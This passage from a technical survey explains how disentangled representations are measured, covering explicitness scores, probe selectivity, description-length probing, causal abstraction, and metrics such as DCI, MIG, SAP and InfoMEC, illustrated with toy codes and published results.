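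Usable information also has a practical advantage over mutual information, which is hard to estimate for long vectors. Xu and colleagues prove bounds on the error in estimating usable information, and these bounds shrink as the sample grows, provided V is not too complex. The definition does not specify which readouts V should contain, and that choice determines what counts as simple.

### How much capacity a readout needs

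Eastwood and colleagues avoid choosing a single limit. They train readouts of increasing capacity κ₁, …, κ_T and plot the test loss ℓ_t of each one, which gives a loss-capacity curve. For a decision tree, which predicts by applying a series of yes/no tests to single coordinates, capacity can be the largest number of tests in a row, known as its depth. If the code reaches its lowest loss, ℓ_min, at step m, the area between the curve and that lowest loss is

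A = Σₜ [½(ℓ_{t−1} + ℓ_t) − ℓ_min] · (κ_t − κ_{t−1}), summed from t = 2 to m.

The explicitness score is then

E = 1 − A / [½(κ_T − κ₁)(ℓ_base − ℓ_best)],

where ℓ_base is the loss of a guess made without the code and ℓ_best is the best possible loss, usually 0. Averaging over the factors gives the score for the whole code. A score of 1 means that the lowest-capacity readout already does as well as any other. A score of 0 means that the loss falls in a straight line from the baseline to the best possible value as capacity grows, and a negative score is possible if most of the improvement comes late.

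For example, suppose we read the square's size with trees of depth 1, 2 and 3 and measure the loss in bits. The separate code needs one test, so A = 0 and E = 1. With the XOR code, one test doesn't help and two are enough, so the loss goes from 1 to 0, A = 0.5 and E = 0.5. With the rotated code, one test can identify only one of the four pictures. This leaves a loss of 0.69 bits, which a second test removes, so E is about 0.66. The rotated code is therefore not simple for a tree, although it is perfectly simple for a linear readout.

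The result also depends on the range of capacities. If the deepest tree has depth 5, the rotated code's score rises to 0.83 and the XOR code's to 0.75, even though neither code has changed and no tree needs more than two tests. A high E also doesn't mean that a code is useful. A code that gives every picture the same vector scores 1, because extra capacity never improves on the first readout. E is therefore only meaningful together with informativeness, the accuracy a readout can reach with as much capacity as it needs.

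### Explicitness on MPI3D and Cars3D

Eastwood and colleagues computed E for six codes of the MPI3D photographs and the Cars3D renderings. Two were artificial: the true factors with a little noise, and a linear mixture of the factors with nearly equal weights. The others were the raw pixels, the ten-coordinate codes of a VAE and a β-VAE, and a 512-coordinate code from ResNet-18, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet photographs.

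The readouts were neural networks, random forests and random Fourier features. The neural networks ranged from a linear readout to one with two wide hidden layers. Each random forest combined the predictions of 100 decision trees, with depths from 1 to 32. The random Fourier features method applied a linear readout to between 16 and 131,072 randomly chosen wave-shaped functions of the code.

| Code | MPI3D: network | MPI3D: Fourier | MPI3D: forest | Cars3D: network | Cars3D: Fourier | Cars3D: forest |
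|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy factors | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| Linearly mixed factors | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.78 |
| VAE | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| β-VAE | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Raw pixels | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

The score can depend heavily on the choice of readout. Linearly mixed factors score perfectly with neural networks, because the simplest network in that family is linear. With random forests, they score below the raw pixels on both datasets, because each test in a tree uses only one coordinate, as with the rotated toy code.

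With neural networks, the raw pixels also score higher than either VAE. This is awkward for Bengio's definition, which includes the word "simple" partly to exclude raw pixels. Much of the advantage probably comes from size, since a linear readout of thousands of pixels has far more adjustable weights than one of ten coordinates. Among ordinary autoencoders on MPI3D, explicitness (E) rose from 0.72 with 10 coordinates to 0.90 with 100 and 0.93 with 500. Eastwood and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a code's size alongside its explicitness.

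They also tested whether E predicts how useful a code is for other tasks. They trained 30 encoders on MPI3D (autoencoders, VAEs and β-VAEs, with 10 or 50 coordinates and five random starting points each) and created 14 tasks. Seven tasks were to predict a random weighted sum of the factors, and seven were to decide whether a particular factor was above its median. The readouts had low capacity, either linear or forests of depth at most 10. Across the codes, the correlation between E and average performance was 0.96 with neural networks and 0.88 with forests, compared with 0.47 and 0.40 for informativeness.

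These correlations are less impressive than they look because the tasks were very close to predicting the factors themselves with weak readouts. Performance on them was therefore nearly the same quantity as the low-capacity end of the loss-capacity curve. E was also not always the best predictor. With forests, the DCI disentanglement score D, which measures whether each coordinate helps predict only one factor, had a correlation of 0.80, and its rank correlation was slightly higher than E's (0.81 against 0.78).

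One objection to E is that it describes a pairing of code and readout, not the code alone. Eastwood and colleagues accept that E depends strongly on how capacity is measured, and that there is no agreed measure of capacity for neural networks. They reply that a code's ease of use depends on how someone will use it, so different readouts should give different scores. They also recomputed E with capacity on a linear scale instead of a logarithmic one, and the ranking of the codes stayed essentially the same, except for raw pixels with neural networks. This is a reasonable defence of using E to rank codes for a known purpose, but a value such as 0.72 means little without the readout family and the range of capacities used to compute it.

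### Did the readout learn the answer itself?

Readouts learn from examples, so a readout's success may come more from its training than from the code. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained readouts, which they call probes, to predict the part of speech of each word in English sentences from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

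A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real tags and 71.2% accurate on the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0. A neural network with a hidden layer of 1,000 units was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real tags but reached 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units barely changed accuracy on the real tags and raised selectivity to 16.6. Selectivity can also rank codes differently than accuracy does. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

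The one-hot code fails the same check. With twenty binary factors, a linear readout of this code has one weight for each of the 1,048,576 pictures, so it can match any random labelling of them and its selectivity is zero. A linear readout of the separate code has only twenty weights and a constant, so it can match little more than half of the random labels.

Pimentel and colleagues reject the question behind control tasks. They argue that if the aim is to measure information, a probe that learns the task from the code shows that the code contains the information. This is right about mutual information, but it does not address how easily the information can be extracted, which is what "simple" refers to.

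The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which prompts a language model, was 74.48% accurate on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether accuracy on random tags comes from the probe alone. The code also contributes, because a probe can memorise a word's tag only if it can recognise the word from its vector. Selectivity is still commonly used, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a baseline for judging probes.

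### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort of reading a factor as the length of a message. Imagine a sender who has the codes and the labels, and a receiver who has only the codes. The sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. In the simpler of their two methods, the online code, this works as follows:

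1. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without compression, which costs log₂ K bits per label if there are K possible labels.
2. Both sides train the same readout on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses the readout to compress the next block. A label to which the readout gives probability q costs −log₂ q bits.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with larger and larger blocks until the receiver has all the labels.

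The total is low if the readout becomes accurate after only a few examples. The other method, the variational code, adds the bits needed to describe the readout's weights to the bits needed to describe the labels given those weights, so it favours readouts with short descriptions. The two methods gave similar results.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a network that had two hidden layers. The table compares the real tags with the random ones. Message lengths are from the variational code, in thousands of bits.

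| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

On layer 1, the accuracies for the real and random tags differed by less than six points, but the message for the random tags was more than five times as long. On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags, so its selectivity was negative, yet the real tags still had the shorter message. The message lengths were stable across ten versions of the probe, whereas selectivity depends heavily on the size of the hidden layer.

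Description length also distinguishes two codes that have the same linear R². Suppose the sender transmits the size of the square for each of the 1,048,576 pictures with twenty binary factors. With the one-hot code, every new picture uses a coordinate whose weight is untrained, so each label takes about one bit and the readout saves nothing. With the separate code, the sender only has to specify which of the twenty coordinates holds the size, which takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, in total.

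### Maps that can match any algorithm

Researchers often want to know whether a trained network uses a factor, not only whether a probe can read it. One approach, causal abstraction, compares the network with an algorithm whose steps are known. For example, a language model might complete a sentence in which two people find a mango and one gives it to the other. A possible algorithm first identifies which name appears again as the giver, then outputs the other name.

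To test whether a network implements a given algorithm, researchers run it on two sentences and apply a reversible map φ to its internal vector for each. They copy the part that is supposed to hold the algorithm's intermediate result from one mapped vector into the other, undo the map, and let the network finish its computation. The network matches the algorithm to the extent that its output changes as the algorithm predicts. The map φ has the same role as the readout in probing, and the same question arises about how complex it may be.

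Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on φ, any network matches any algorithm for its task. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one;
- different inputs always give different internal vectors;
- every layer can lead to every output;
- the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order;
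- the network solves the task.

The reversible map that sends (c₁, c₂) to (c₁ XOR c₂, c₂) turns the toy XOR code into the separate code. If such maps are allowed, the two codes count as equivalent.

Experiments showed that the problem arises in practice, even in networks that cannot do the task. In the task with two names, Sutter and colleagues trained complex maps for Pythia language models with random weights, and the models matched the algorithm 100% of the time. With linear maps, the match improved during training roughly as the model's skill at the task did. This suggests that linear maps are more informative, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify that intuition formally. Allowing only linear maps may miss factors that a network stores nonlinearly, but if any map is allowed, a perfect match is no evidence of anything. They compare this dilemma to the older debate about the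 complexity of probes, which they consider unresolved.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a reasonable amount of data. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, it did poorly.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, base their reply on this kind of failure. They compare the theorem to older philosophical arguments that, under a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements any computation. They are willing to accept that a network implements an algorithm even under a very complicated map, because the map in principle lets someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such map gives a good explanation. A good explanation should predict what the network will do with new inputs, and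 a map foreign to how the network works is unlikely to do so. They see this as part of the case for linear maps, but think the right limit on complexity may differ between kinds of system and task. A test of predictions is easier to defend than a fixed rule about complexity, but it has to be carried out separately in each case.

Restricting the transformation to linear maps doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with one extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the output. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the two, so that swapping the "gender" part of the vector changes "is" to "are", as if the model made verbs agree with gender.

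Using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, they found similar cases in real models. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found a two-dimensional part of the vector that seemed to control the carried 1 in two-digit addition. But removing that part lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model probably does not rely on it, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

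Bengio's condition requires only that a simple transformation exist, so it is weaker than a claim about what a network uses. The model with the extra neuron meets the condition for gender because a linear readout can read gender directly from that neuron, even though the model itself doesn't use it.

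## One factor per coordinate and the scores that measure it

The rotated toy code has perfect linear readouts for size and position, but neither of its coordinates alone determines either factor. Many researchers would call it entangled because they want each factor to have its own coordinate. This requires a code to be both modular, meaning that each coordinate carries information about at most one factor, and compact, meaning that each factor occupies only one coordinate.

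The separate code is both modular and compact. The duplicated code is modular but not compact, because the size occupies two coordinates. A "packed" code, with 2s + p in one coordinate and 0 in the other, is compact but not modular. It gives the four pictures the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, so each factor occupies only one coordinate, but both factors share that coordinate. The rotated code is neither modular nor compact.

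An accurate linear readout therefore doesn't guarantee modularity or compactness, and a modular, compact representation may not have one. Suppose one coordinate takes the values 4, 1, 6, 3, 5 and 2 for the six dSprites scales, ordered from smallest to largest. The coordinate determines the scale exactly and need not encode anything else, but the best linear readout of scale from it has an R² of almost 0. This is why *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss* (Ridgeway and Mozer, 2018) lists explicitness, the existence of a simple readout, as a separate criterion.

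Modularity and compactness can conflict. If a code has ten coordinates for five factors, and each coordinate encodes exactly one factor, some factors must take up more than one coordinate. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) recommends putting modularity first in such cases. Ridgeway and Mozer leave compactness out of their definition of disentanglement.

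### One property, several names

In *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, Eastwood and Williams (2018) independently arrived at nearly the same criteria but gave them different names. They call modularity "disentanglement", so the word can mean either the whole goal or one part of it.

| Property | Ridgeway and Mozer | Eastwood and Williams | Scores explained below |
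|---|---|---|---|
| Each coordinate carries at most one factor | modularity | disentanglement | D, modularity score, InfoM |
| Each factor occupies one coordinate | compactness | completeness | C, SAP, MIG, InfoC |
| A readout recovers each factor | explicitness, if the readout is simple | informativeness | InfoE, for linear readouts |

The names of the scores are no clearer. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) presented the mutual information gap (MIG) as a measure of disentanglement, but Hsu and colleagues point out that it measures only compactness. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) classifies both MIG and an older score, SAP, as measures of completeness. The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores share their names with training methods, but researchers can apply the scores to any code. To avoid this confusion, Carbonneau and colleagues call them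 Z-diff and Z-min Variance.

### Holding a factor fixed

One family of scores controls the factors and watches how the coordinates respond. The team that introduced the β-VAE in 2017 also proposed the β-VAE score, which works as follows:

1. Choose a factor at random, and draw pairs of pictures that share its value but are otherwise random.
2. Encode both pictures in each pair, and take the absolute difference in each coordinate.
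3. Average these differences over the pairs, a = (1/N) Σₙ |cₙ − cₙ′|. This vector is one example, and its label is the chosen factor.
4. Repeat to build a training set, and train a linear classifier to name the factor from the vector. The classifier's accuracy is the score.

With the separate code, pairs that share a size give averages near (0, ½) and pairs that share a position give averages near (½, 0), so the classifier is always right. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses 64 pairs for each example.

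However, the classifier can also succeed by elimination. Suppose a code stores only the position. Its average difference is 0 when the pictures share a position and about ½ when they share a size, so the code gets a perfect score without any information about size. In *Disentangling by Factorising*, Kim and Mnih (2018) demonstrated this flaw with a trained β-VAE that stored the horizontal position, vertical position and scale of dSprites shapes but not their orientation. It still scored 100% on those four factors.

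Kim and Mnih proposed a replacement, the FactorVAE score:

1. Encode a large sample of pictures, and compute each coordinate's standard deviation.
2. Choose a factor, fix it at a random value, and draw a batch of pictures in which the other factors vary.
3. Divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, and record which coordinate varies least within the batch.
4. Repeat, counting the number of times Vᵢⱼ that coordinate i varied least when factor j was fixed.
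5. For new batches, find the coordinate i that varies least and guess the factor with the largest Vᵢⱼ. The share of correct guesses is the score.

The batch size is a free choice. *A Sober Look* uses 64 pictures and discards coordinates that barely vary over the whole dataset, while *Hyperprior Induced Unsupervised Disentanglement of Latent Representations* (2018) uses 200. The guessing rule has no weights to train. Elimination no longer works on the code that stores only the position, because that code's single coordinate always varies least. The guess is therefore right half the time, no better than chance.

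Chen and colleagues say that the FactorVAE score detects whether factors line up with coordinates and that the β-VAE score does not. Small examples support this only in part. In the rotated code, both coordinates vary equally whichever factor is fixed, so both scores fall to chance. Rotating the separate code by 30 degrees instead of 45 gives c₁ = 0.87s − 0.5p and c₂ = 0.5s + 0.87p. When size is fixed, c₁ has a third of the variance of c₂, and when position is fixed, c₂ has a third of the variance of c₁. Both scores are then a perfect 1, although each coordinate mixes the two factors.

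The FactorVAE score does not require compactness, although Ridgeway and Mozer describe it as covering both compactness and modularity. The duplicated code scores 1 because both copies of the size vary least when the size is fixed. Carbonneau and colleagues likewise found that none of the intervention-based scores they tested penalised codes for lacking compactness.

The interventional robustness score (IRS) of Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, looks for the worst case. For a coordinate c that should represent the size s and ignore the position p, it is

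IRS = 1 − E_s[max_p |E(c | s) − E(c | s, p)|] / max_{s,p} |E(c) − E(c | s, p)|,

where E is an average. The numerator is the furthest that a change in position can move the coordinate while the size stays fixed, averaged over sizes. The denominator is the furthest that it can move when nothing stays fixed. In the rotated code, s + p averages ½ for a small square, and setting the position moves it by ½ at most. With neither factor fixed, it averages 1 and can move by 1, so the score is 1 − ½ = ½.

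Because IRS uses the maximum, a rare combination of factors that disturbs a coordinate counts in full, whereas it would hardly affect an average. Researchers can also apply IRS to a group of coordinates by measuring the distance between average vectors. Suter and colleagues estimate the score from existing labelled data, so it requires no new experiments despite its name. The computing time grows linearly with the size of the dataset.

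### Inspecting the readout

A second family trains readouts to predict the factors and then examines which coordinates they use. Eastwood and Williams summarise a readout in a table of importances, where Rᵢⱼ is the importance of coordinate cᵢ for predicting factor zⱼ. Suppose there are L coordinates and K factors. To score the modularity of coordinate i, divide its importances by their sum, Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ, and compute

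Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ.

This is 1 minus the entropy of the coordinate's importances, scaled so that the largest possible entropy is 1. It equals 1 if the coordinate matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score D is an average in which each coordinate counts in proportion to its total importance, so unused coordinates have no effect. The compactness of factor j uses the importances of all the coordinates for that factor. With P̃ᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₗ Rₗⱼ,

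Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ P̃ᵢⱼ log_L P̃ᵢⱼ,

and C is the average over factors. Together with informativeness, these are the DCI scores.

Because Dᵢ is based on entropy, it drops sharply when a coordinate has even a little importance for a second factor. With two factors, a coordinate whose importance is 90% for size and 10% for position has a Dᵢ of only 0.53. With a linear readout, the rotated code gets the worst possible scores, D = C = 0, because the readouts for size and position both give the two coordinates weights of equal magnitude. The code rotated by 30 degrees gets perfect results on both intervention scores, but its D and C are about 0.05.

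Eastwood and Williams measured importance in two ways. The first used a lasso, a linear readout with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of its weights, which pushes many of them to zero. They took the size of each weight as the importance of its coordinate. The second used a random forest, where a coordinate's importance is the share of cases that the trees split using it. Eastwood and colleagues later used SAGE, a general method that measures how much each coordinate contributes to accuracy, so that neural networks could also serve as readouts.

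The choice of readout affects the scores. Eastwood and Williams rendered 200,000 pictures of a teapot with five factors: two viewing angles and the amounts of red, green and blue. They compared ten-coordinate codes from a VAE, a β-VAE, principal component analysis (PCA) and InfoGAN. PCA finds the directions in which the pixels vary most. InfoGAN trains an image generator so that another network can recover some of the generator's inputs from the picture.

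| Code | D, lasso | D, forest | C, lasso | C, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| VAE | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| β-VAE | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

Changing the readout from a lasso to a forest raised D by between 0.16 and 0.24, far more than the three neural-network methods differed from one another. A value of D therefore means little without the name of the readout. The ranking was steadier, with InfoGAN first and PCA last on every measure. Even InfoGAN used three coordinates for the horizontal viewing angle, which is circular.

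When a code contains duplicate coordinates, C depends on the model used to compute it. If a forest uses both copies of the size equally, the duplicated toy code has a compactness of 1 − log₃ 2 = 0.37 for size and 1 for position, so C is about 0.68. But a lasso's penalty is no larger when all the weight is on one copy, in which case C is 1. Carbonneau and colleagues found this effect in artificial codes with eight coordinates. The lasso gave C = 1.0 whether each factor filled two coordinates or four, while the forest gave 0.7 for two and 0.4 for four. Equal splitting would give 0.67 and 0.33, so the forest's scores were close to correct, while the lasso's did not reflect the duplication at all.

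SAP, short for Separated Attribute Predictability, avoids this problem by testing one coordinate at a time. Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, fit a separate readout from each coordinate to each factor. If Sᵢⱼ is the R² of the linear readout from coordinate i to factor j, then

SAP = (1/K) Σⱼ (highest Sᵢⱼ − second-highest Sᵢⱼ).

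In the rotated code, each coordinate predicts each factor with an R² of ½, so every gap is 0. For factors that are categories, such as shape, SAP uses classification accuracy instead of R². An irrelevant coordinate still gives 50% accuracy on a two-valued factor, so if we treat size and position as categories, even the separate code scores only 0.5. Kumar and colleagues caution that a low SAP score does not rule out good disentanglement, since two coordinates may both represent the same factor and nothing else.

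### Counting bits

The third family replaces trained readouts with mutual information. MIG has the same form as SAP:

MIG = (1/K) Σⱼ [I(cₐ; zⱼ) − I(c_b; zⱼ)] / H(zⱼ),

where cₐ and c_b are the coordinates with the most and second-most information about factor j. In the rotated code, s + p is 0 or 2 half the time, which settles the size, and 1 the rest of the time, which leaves it at even odds. It therefore carries half a bit about size. The same holds for every other pairing of coordinate and factor, so MIG is 0.

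Chen and colleagues considered averaging only the highest information for each factor. That would give the rotated code 0.5 and the duplicated code a perfect 1. Subtracting the second-highest information lowers these scores to 0 and 0.5. They wanted this penalty because they believed a disentangled code should have only one coordinate for each factor.

MIG does not penalize a coordinate that holds several factors. The packed code, which stores 2s + p, has a MIG of 1 because one coordinate carries a full bit about each factor and the other is constant. MIG-sup, which Carbonneau and colleagues describe as a companion score, takes the gap in mutual information between the two factors that each coordinate is most informative about. If we ignore the constant coordinate, the packed code's MIG-sup is 0.

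Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score also works coordinate by coordinate. It compares the information that coordinate i carries about its main factor zₐ with what it carries about the others:

Modularityᵢ = 1 − Σ_{j≠a} I(cᵢ; zⱼ)² / [(K − 1) I(cᵢ; zₐ)²].

The overall score is the plain average over coordinates. Because of the squares, it is lenient about small leaks.

Hsu and colleagues combined modularity, explicitness and compactness in a set of three scores called InfoMEC. They first divide the mutual information by the entropy of the factor, Nᵢⱼ = I(cᵢ; zⱼ) / H(zⱼ), and discard coordinates that barely vary. Then

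InfoM = [(1/L) Σᵢ (maxⱼ Nᵢⱼ / Σⱼ Nᵢⱼ) − 1/K] / (1 − 1/K).

The fraction inside the sum is the share of a coordinate's information that concerns its main factor. The rest of the formula rescales the average so that its lowest possible value is 0. InfoC swaps the roles of coordinates and factors. InfoE is the usable information about a factor that a linear readout can get from the whole code, as a share of that factor's uncertainty.

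They chose a share over a gap because a gap ignores every factor after the top two. Suppose one coordinate has normalised information of 0.5, 0.4, 0 and 0 about four factors, and another has 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. The gap between the top two values is 0.1 for both coordinates, but the top value's share of the total is 0.56 for the first and 0.29 for the second.

Scores for the same property can differ widely. A coordinate that is equally informative about two of ten factors and uninformative about the other eight gets 0.89 from Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity formula, 0.44 from InfoM and 0 from MIG-sup. D would be 0.70 if the importances matched the information. The modularity score is nearly perfect even though the coordinate mixes two factors evenly.

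Mutual information is easy to compute for coordinates with a few possible values but must be estimated for continuous ones. Many researchers sort the values into bins and count how many fall in each. Hsu and colleagues instead used a method based on the distances between neighbouring points, because binned estimates depend on how the bins are chosen. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) adopted InfoMEC on the grounds that mutual information avoids the potential bias of measures that rely on trained predictors.

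Hsu and colleagues tested several autoencoders on four image sets, with twice as many coordinates as factors. Their own method, QLAE, restricts each coordinate to ten learned values. Its average InfoM was 0.76, compared with 0.59 for a β-VAE and 0.40 for a plain autoencoder. On 3D Shapes, its InfoM was 0.95. QLAE also had the highest average D.

The two sets of scores disagreed on which of two models was more compact. Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE, a VAE with an extra penalty on statistical dependence between coordinates, had a higher InfoC than QLAE (0.59 against 0.50) but a lower C (0.27 against 0.47). Across all the results, the rank correlation between InfoC and C was 0.59, compared with 0.80 between InfoM and D.

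### The toy codes side by side

The table gives the scores of four toy codes. D and C come from a linear readout, except for the XOR code, where they come from a decision tree that must test both coordinates to find the size.

| Score | Separate | Rotated | Duplicated | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| FactorVAE | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| IRS | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.31 |
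| C | 1 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| SAP | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| MIG | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Modularity | 1 | 0 | 1 | undefined |
| InfoM | 1 | 0 | 1 | undefined |
| InfoC | 1 | 0 | 0.63 | undefined |
| InfoE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Chance level is 0.5 for the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores. The XOR code scores 0.75 when ties are broken at random. The SAP values use R².

MIG and SAP cannot distinguish the duplicated code from the XOR code. Both codes have a gap of 1 for position and 0 for size. The gap for size is 0 in the duplicated code because two coordinates each carry the full bit (1 − 1 = 0), and in the XOR code because no single coordinate carries any information about size (0 − 0 = 0). Most users would much rather have a redundant copy of a factor than one that can't be read from any single coordinate.

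JEMMIG, a variant of MIG covered by Carbonneau and colleagues, does tell them apart. For each factor z, it is

1 − [H(z, cₐ) − I(z; cₐ) + I(z; c_b)] / [H(z) + log₂ B],

where H(z, cₐ) is the joint entropy of the factor and its best coordinate, and B is the number of bins for the coordinate's values. The joint entropy is high when the coordinate varies for reasons unrelated to the factor. With two bins, the duplicated code scores 0.75 and the XOR code 0.5.

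The undefined entries come from the XOR code's first coordinate, which has no information about either factor, so the formulas divide zero by zero. Software often avoids this by adding a tiny constant to the denominator. In the modularity formula, that gives the coordinate a score of 1 and makes the XOR code perfectly modular. This agrees with the definition, which requires each coordinate to carry at most one factor. D is also 1 with a linear readout, because the readout gives neither coordinate any weight for the size and only the position counts. Ridgeway and Mozer warn that their modularity score does not measure whether each factor is well represented, so they report explicitness alongside it. InfoE has this role in the table, where it separates the XOR code from the duplicated one.

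Carbonneau and colleagues recommend reporting each property separately and for each factor. The XOR code shows why per-factor scores are useful, since its MIG of 0.5 is the average of 1 for position and 0 for size.

### Should coordinates matter?

Separate coordinates are useful in practice because people can inspect and adjust them one at a time. To enlarge the small square on the right in the separate code, we change the first coordinate from 0 to 1. In the rotated code, we have to raise both coordinates, moving from (1, −1) to (2, 0). Changing only the first gives (2, −1), which does not correspond to any picture. Separate coordinates also let a user keep a factor, such as the lighting, from affecting a prediction by leaving out its coordinates, as Kumar and colleagues mention.

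A linear readout would find the right direction in the rotated code, but fitting one requires labelled examples. Without labels, researchers usually vary one coordinate at a time and look at the pictures the decoder produces. Kim and Mnih consider this slow and subjective, but at the time they saw no other viable option for data whose true factors are unknown. This inspection works only if the factors line up with the coordinates, because a person can check ten coordinates but not the infinitely many directions in a ten-dimensional space.

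One objection is that the axes may be arbitrary. If the next layer of a network multiplies the code by a matrix, we can rotate the code and adjust the matrix to compensate without changing the network's output. Eastwood and Williams acknowledge a related problem with D and C. For some data, such as linear mixtures of factors whose joint distribution rotation doesn't change, methods can recover the factors only up to a rotation. D and C then depend on an arbitrary rotation, but informativeness remains valid. They considered using the true factors to find the rotation that best aligns the code, but decided against it because they wanted to evaluate models that would have no access to those factors in use.

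Carbonneau and colleagues take the opposite view. They argue that rotating a perfectly disentangled code leaves the factors as independent as before, and that a good score should detect this by measuring the code along the right axes. The strength of their argument depends on the training method. Training a plain autoencoder does little to favour one set of axes. A VAE usually adds noise to each coordinate separately, so rotating the code can change its training objective, and Carbonneau and colleagues accept that this indirectly encourages alignment. Ridgeway and Mozer's own training method also favours particular axes, because it separates classes along individual coordinates.

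The other objection is that many factors do not fit into one number. An angle is the simplest example, but Carbonneau and colleagues also discuss a speaker's identity, which includes pitch, speech rate and many features that even experts cannot list. The light in a scene has a position, direction, colour, size and intensity. To measure compactness fairly, someone would have to divide each of these factors into its smallest parts. This is a good reason not to require compactness, but a weaker argument against modularity, since several coordinates can represent the speaker without representing anything else.

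With linear readouts, the rotated code meets the condition in Bengio's 2017 sentence as fully as the separate code does, so the condition does not distinguish between them. Separate coordinates add little if labels are available and users will read the code with a linear readout, but they may affect whether people can find the factors at all if they have to do so by looking.

Some recent work assigns each factor a group of coordinates or a subspace. *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* (Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025), a survey of autoencoders for language, describes an ideal in which the code space divides into one subspace for each factor, such as sentiment or tense. The readout for a factor, preferably linear, depends only on the part of the code in that factor's subspace. The rotated toy code meets both this standard and the symmetry definition.

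The older scores remain in use, sometimes adapted to groups of coordinates. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GDLAM*, report modularity, MIG and DCI for a model that learns from videos of robots and people. The model encodes what has changed between two successive frames as four groups of 32 numbers. The factors are seven numbers that describe the robot's movement. Yang and colleagues score modularity by pooling the information within each group and applying Ridgeway and Mozer's formula to the groups.

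| Score | GDLAM | Range of five earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity | 0.86 | 0.45–0.58 |
| MIG | 0.68 | 0.28–0.37 |
| DCI | 0.88 | 0.49–0.60 |

The comparison favours GDLAM in one respect, because Yang and colleagues treat the code of each earlier model as a single block. A block that is informative about several of the seven numbers cannot be modular, even if each of its coordinates encodes only one of them. Part of GDLAM's margin in modularity may therefore come from how they grouped the coordinates. Scoring groups removes the requirement that each factor have a single coordinate, but the result then depends on how the coordinates are grouped.

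## Whether the true factors can be recovered from data

Researchers usually cannot compute scores such as D and MIG because the true factors are unknown for most data. It therefore matters whether we can trust a training method to find the factors without that check. Factors are identifiable if, given unlimited data and the method's assumptions, every code that perfectly fits the data matches the true factors up to a stated ambiguity.

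### Three grades of recovery

Some ambiguity is unavoidable because nothing in a picture determines whether size or position should come first in the code, or whether position should increase from the left or from the right. The strictest of the usual standards for recovery therefore allows any order and scale, including a change of sign. A looser standard also allows each factor to be distorted separately, for example by storing the cube of the position. Another allows any invertible linear mix of the factors.

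Eastwood and colleagues proved which perfect scores imply each grade. In the table, D stands for modularity, C for compactness, I for informativeness and E for explicitness.

| Recovery up to | Example, for size s and position p | One factor per coordinate | Exact linear readout | Scores that imply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order and scale | (−2p, 3s) | yes | yes | D = C = I = E = 1 |
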